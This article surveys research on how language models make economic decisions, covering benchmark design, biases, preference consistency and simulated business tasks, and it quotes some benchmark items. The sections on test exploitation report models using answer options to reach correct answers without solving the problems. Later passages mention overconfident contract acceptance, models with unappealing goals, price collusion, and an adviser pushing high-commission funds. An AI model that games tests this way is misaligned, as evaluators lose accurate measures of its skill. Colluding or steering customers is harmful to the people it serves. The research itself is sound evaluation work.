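- Completeness: the model chooses between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then sees the same options in reverse order. It fails if its choice changes or if it calls the options incomparable.
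- Transitivity: the model compares three options in pairs. In one set, they are a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death.
- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. The chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
- Independence: the model compares two gambles, then compares them again after the researchers mix each with the same third gamble.

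Models with reasoning turned on satisfied the axioms more often. The independence test is easier than it sounds, though. In the published example, both options pay $10 a third of the time, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. The $30 option is never worse, so even someone who gives extra weight to certainty would choose it. The prompts for continuity and independence also told the model to maximize its money, so these tests partly measure how well it follows that instruction. STEER's certainty-effect questions are a harder test of independence.

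Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, in more detail. Given no instruction about its goal, the model was close to risk-neutral and showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. STEER's standard scoring rewards that behavior.

Reasoning did not remove every bias. The model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. It also showed a reversed endowment effect, asking less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful may teach it to offer fair prices. The model also needed less compensation for longer delays, which makes no economic sense. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did not make that mistake.

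The model's attitude to risk was also easy to change. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, but when told to act angry, it accepted some gambles that lost money on average. A user who gives a financial assistant an emotional persona could therefore change its advice without meaning to.

### More human preferences, more rational beliefs

A second study of biases found that more capable models do not always follow expected utility more closely. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as how to update a probability. Each model answered each question 100 times, and the researchers classified the answers as rational,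 human-like or other. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024.

One preference question has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second.

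Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure amount both times. They classify gambling both times as "other", though it would be just as consistent. Their standard therefore favors risk aversion, which STEER marks as a mistake in some of its questions, so "rational" scores in the two studies are not equivalent.

The table shows the results for the largest recent model from each of the four companies.

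| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models were less human-like on preferences and less rational on beliefs. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one of the six preference questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models pick up human preferences from training on people's ratings of their answers, and that more data and computing power help them get probabilities right.

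Attempts to correct the biases had little success. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers on three questions about risk by about 29 points. The models may have imitated the biases described in the summary.

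The results for preferences seem to conflict with those of Tak and colleagues, but the models were different. Bini and colleagues tested models from before reasoning models were common, and asked only for a brief explanation with each choice. In their data, models gave more rational answers when they described their thinking as analytical. This result and the gains from self-explanation in 2024 suggest that working through a problem matters more for these questions than model size does.

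The available evidence on models from 2026 comes from a different kind of test, in which models run a simulated startup for 500 days. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a simple rule of thumb ended with $15.76 million, more than every model except Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The researchers estimated the highest achievable result at roughly $2.2 billion. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept trying new strategies as conditions changed, while the older Opus 4.7 mostly cut costs and saved cash, which kept the company in business but unprofitable.

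## Does a good score show that a model can be trusted with economic decisions?

A perfect STEER score would show that a model can pick the right option when someone else has described the decision, stated the probabilities and listed the choices. A model that manages a budget or runs a shop has to do much of that work itself, and its choices have to fit together over months. It also needs a goal that its user would accept.

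### Working backwards from the options

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can sometimes use the options to find the answer. Raman and colleagues found models doing this on STEER-ME's profit-maximization questions. In one, John makes wallets and must decide how much capital to add for tomorrow's market. He has 3.3 units, and K units of capital produce 3.97 × K^0.45 wallets. Tomorrow's price is uncertain but averages 2.74. Tomorrow's revenue is discounted to 37% of its value, and adding x units of capital costs x².

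An economist would look for the amount of capital at which adding a little more raises cost as much as revenue, about 0.44 units. GPT-4o instead calculated the profit for each option and picked the highest.

| Option: capital added | Discounted revenue minus cost |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 1.10 | 6.64 |
| 0.09 | 6.97 |

Every correct answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers spot-checked used this shortcut. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, and random guessing would get 25%. In free text, with no options at all, no model they tested got more than 10% right. (They did not test o1-preview this way.)

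The researchers also replaced one option with "No other option is correct". On questions where that was the right answer, accuracy dropped by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. So even o1-preview, the strongest model, probably did better partly because the right answer was normally listed, although models may also just choose that kind of option less often.

Options can give hints in less obvious ways. On questions about total market demand, models often failed to multiply one shopper's demand by the number of shoppers unless they could see the options while reasoning. If a model calculates 12 units and every option is in the tens of thousands, the gap is a sign that it has missed a step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% as the correct answers went from five digits to six.

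Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, looked at how widespread the problem is. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including STEER-ME, and presented the questions in several ways:

- The model sees only the question and answers in free text.
- The model sees the question and the options, then reasons.
- The model reasons about the question first, then sees the options and names a letter.
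- The model sees the options without the question.
- "No other option is correct" takes the place of one option.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve, because it already got 77% right in free text.

Lucky guesses explain part of the difference between free-text and multiple-choice scores. Suppose a model gets 60% right in free text and 90% with four options. If it guessed on the 40% it couldn't solve, it would get a quarter of those right, for a total of 70%. The options must have helped in some other way to add the other 20 points. Nearly every model did better than guessing on the unsolved questions would predict. Choosing the option closest to a wrong free-text answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a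 reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

Some models could beat chance without seeing the question, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did so by 13 points on average. The problem was worst in benchmarks that were multiple-choice from the start. STEER-ME is less vulnerable because its answers are numbers or formulas and a program generates the wrong options. Using ten options instead of four, with more tempting wrong answers, did not reliably solve the problem.

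Making models finish their reasoning before they saw the options did work, and multiple-choice scores were then a good guide to free-text performance. This is hard to do with reasoning models, which start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. A tester can switch off the reasoning at that point in a few models, such as Qwen3, but free text is the safer test for the rest.

The original STEER did not use the procedure that hides the options, although Raman and colleagues later credited it with doing so. Some of the improvement from self-explanation may therefore have come from the models seeing the options.

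For many STEER questions, it hardly matters that the model chooses from a list. Someone deciding between two job offers has to know what they are, so the options are part of the decision. A manager with quotes from four suppliers is also right to work out the profit from each. The scores most in doubt are for questions with a calculated answer, such as a probability under Bayes' rule, where a real user would not have a list to choose from.

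### Do the model's own choices fit together?

STEER's transitivity questions state someone's preferences and ask what follows from them. A model can answer every question correctly and still have inconsistent preferences of its own. Suppose a model that books travel prefers a beach trip to a city trip, a city trip to a mountain trip, and a mountain trip to a beach trip, and will pay $1 to swap any trip for one it prefers. If it starts with the mountain trip, it will swap that for the city trip, then the beach trip, then the mountain trip again, and will have spent $3 to end up with the trip it started with.

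1. A trader offers the city trip for the mountain trip and $1. The model accepts.
2. The trader offers the beach trip for the city trip and $1. The model accepts.
3. The trader offers the mountain trip for the beach trip and $1. The model accepts.

The model has its original trip back and is $3 poorer. After 100 rounds it will have lost $300. Economists call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because the beach trip would need a higher utility than the city trip, the city trip a higher utility than the mountain trip, and the mountain trip a higher utility than the beach trip.

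A model that could predict the whole cycle of trades could refuse the first one. That ability offers less protection to an agent that handles thousands of separate requests and retains little between them.

Andrews proposes testing whether a model's own choices satisfy certain axioms, which requires no answer key. Theorems show that choices satisfy these axioms if and only if some objective of the relevant kind can explain the choices. If a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices will reveal an inconsistency.

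One of the theorems, by the economist Sydney Afriat, applies to shopping. Suppose a model has $10 to spend in each of two weeks.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

In week 1, the model could have bought the week 2 basket for $8 and had $2 left for more food. It chose the week 1 basket instead, which implies that it prefers that one. But in week 2, it could have bought the week 1 basket for $8, and it chose the week 2 basket. If more food is always better, no utility function can explain both choices.

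A tester can also measure how severe the inconsistency is by calculating how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradiction to disappear. In this example they would have to shrink to 80% of their size, so the model scores 0.8, while a perfectly consistent model scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues, higher than human subjects scored in similar experiments. That study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

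Another of the theorems, by Bruno de Finetti, covers probabilities. A model that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. It would then spend $1.20 on two tickets that together are certain to return $1. A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives a test of whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can explain a model's investments. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have run that test on language models.

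This approach avoids the dispute over risk neutrality. The square-root agent, which STEER marks wrong for its caution, would pass all of Andrews's tests. The tests also have no answer options to exploit, because the model chooses how much to buy or what probability to state.

Some of STEER's questions do test consistency. The certainty-effect questions, for example, require two choices that agree. But the model sees both choices in the same question and can make them match. Andrews would put the same problem to a model in different words and count any change of answer as a violation. Andrews also cites a 2025 study in which telling models to act in a role, such as a biotechnology expert, made their choices much less consistent, and therefore suggests keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions.

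A model can also pass a test of consistency while making poor decisions. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, whatever they are, its choices are perfectly consistent, but the same rule would split retirement savings equally between an index fund and lottery tickets.

### Acting when the facts are unknown

STEER's questions usually supply the payoffs and probabilities, but in business an agent often has to discover them by trial and error. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests this with three simulated jobs. In each, a model acts for 100 periods, gets feedback after every action and can write notes to itself.

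- **Procurement:** The model buys bundles of equipment on a fixed budget, without knowing how useful each product is. It learns only how many workers each purchase plan would support.
- **Scheduling:** The model assigns workers to tasks without knowing who suits what. After each attempt, it hears about one or more pairs of a worker and a task that would both be better off together than with their current matches.
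- **Pricing:** The model sets prices and sees the resulting sales and profits. Demand keeps shifting in a regular pattern, so it has to work out the pattern and stay ahead of it.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Scores on the hardest level rose with release date, by an average of 41 percentage points per year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 out of 100 on the hardest procurement problems and was also the best at pricing, while GPT-5 was the best at scheduling.

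The reasoning model o4-mini came third in procurement, which involves the most arithmetic, but fifth in scheduling and sixth in pricing, so being good at calculation was not enough to do well in all three. A high score on STEER's arithmetic and expected-value questions might be a reasonable guide to how a model would do in procurement, but a poor guide to scheduling and pricing.

A model can make expensive mistakes and still score well. In procurement, only the best of the 100 plans counts, so 99 bad ones don't lower the score. In scheduling, only the last assignment counts, and in pricing, only the last 50 periods. A real company would pay for its failed experiments, as the models in the simulated startup did.

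Fish and colleagues simplified their simulations so that they could use the underlying formulas to calculate the best possible result and see how close a model came to it. They contrast this with VendingBench, a more realistic simulation of running a vending machine, where the score has no defined upper limit. A profit in VendingBench shows that a model did something right, but readers can't tell from it how much more the model could have earned.

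An agent also has to know its own limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write code. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and its code worked, and lost $1 if the code failed. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered.

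The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximizing expected utility, given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose a model earns $1 on a contract if it succeeds at the task and loses $1 if it fails. It thinks it has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, when the true figure is 50%. It expects to make 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1, or 60 cents, on each contract, so it accepts them all and on average makes nothing. This model would get full marks on a test that supplied the 80% figure.

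Some models learned from failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious about acting on its estimates, though it was still overconfident and no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit throughout.

The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate. In another experiment, they let some models reason during long programming jobs and asked for a new estimate after every step. The reasoning models were no better at predicting their success, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

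If a model chooses sensibly given its estimates, a developer can replace the estimates, for example with the model's actual success rate on similar jobs, without having to change how the model makes decisions.

### A consistent agent with a bad goal

A bank's assistant that always recommends the fund paying the bank the highest commission is a bad adviser, even though its choices are transitive, nobody can run a money pump on it, and its probabilities may be excellent. Andrews argues more generally that even if a model satisfies every axiom of subjective expected utility, its beliefs and utility function "could be terrible".

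This is a practical concern if models are developing consistent values of their own. Andrews describes a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models mostly satisfied the expected utility axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals. In 2026, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar stress-tested models' preferences further and found that much incoherence remained. Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested.

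If Mazeika and colleagues are right, a badly directed model that scores better for consistency could be more dangerous, because it would pursue its goal more effectively, so a developer would want to check the model's goals. If the critics are right, many models don't yet have a stable goal to inspect, and a developer would want to check consistency, because a model that behaved well in one conversation may not do so in the next. STEER's accuracy score doesn't directly measure goals or consistency.

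STEER often avoids the issue by stating the goal in the question, such as finding the job with the highest expected salary. That is reasonable for a test of skill, and users can also give an agent explicit goals, but instructions rarely cover every tradeoff. Fish and colleagues therefore also built "litmus tests", which measure what a model does when two goals conflict and neither answer is wrong. In one test, a manager assigning tasks to workers can either produce more in total or treat the workers more equally.

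Each litmus test also checks whether the model's choices are consistent and whether it can do the task when it has only one goal. Without these checks, a model that picked at random could look like one that valued both goals equally. Most recent models did well on both checks. In a test of patience about money, 36 variations of the prompt made little difference to the results. A third litmus test examines whether models that set prices collude or compete. Collusion may be the most profitable choice, but a company that wants to obey competition law would need to know whether a model colludes before letting it set prices.

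### The authors' own caveats

Raman and colleagues acknowledge several limits of STEER. It mostly tests one skill at a time, while a real decision may need several at once. If a decision takes five skills and a model gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. Real decisions can also involve much more background information than a STEER question contains. An agent might have to find the two relevant prices in a year of company emails before it can compare them.

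Without a human baseline, it is also hard to say what score is good enough. A model that gets 85% of the questions right might be better or worse than the adviser it would replace. Even a model that is better on average could be riskier. Raman and colleagues warn that language models are much harder to validate than conventional programs and that occasional errors could do serious harm.

STEER describes its results as lower bounds on what the models could achieve, because better prompts might raise the scores. That is true of performance on the test, but the models could do worse at work, where there may be no answer options to check an answer against.

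Raman and colleagues still argue for testing models before using them. In STEER-ME, they point out that financial advisers, budget planners and economists have to show that they know the fundamentals, and they think models should too. Failing an exam is a good reason not to hire a financial adviser, even though passing one doesn't prove that they will be good at the job. A model that can't pick the better of two gambles when the question states all the odds is unlikely to do better when it has to estimate the odds itself. A developer can find that out with a few hundred questions, before putting any customer's money at risk.
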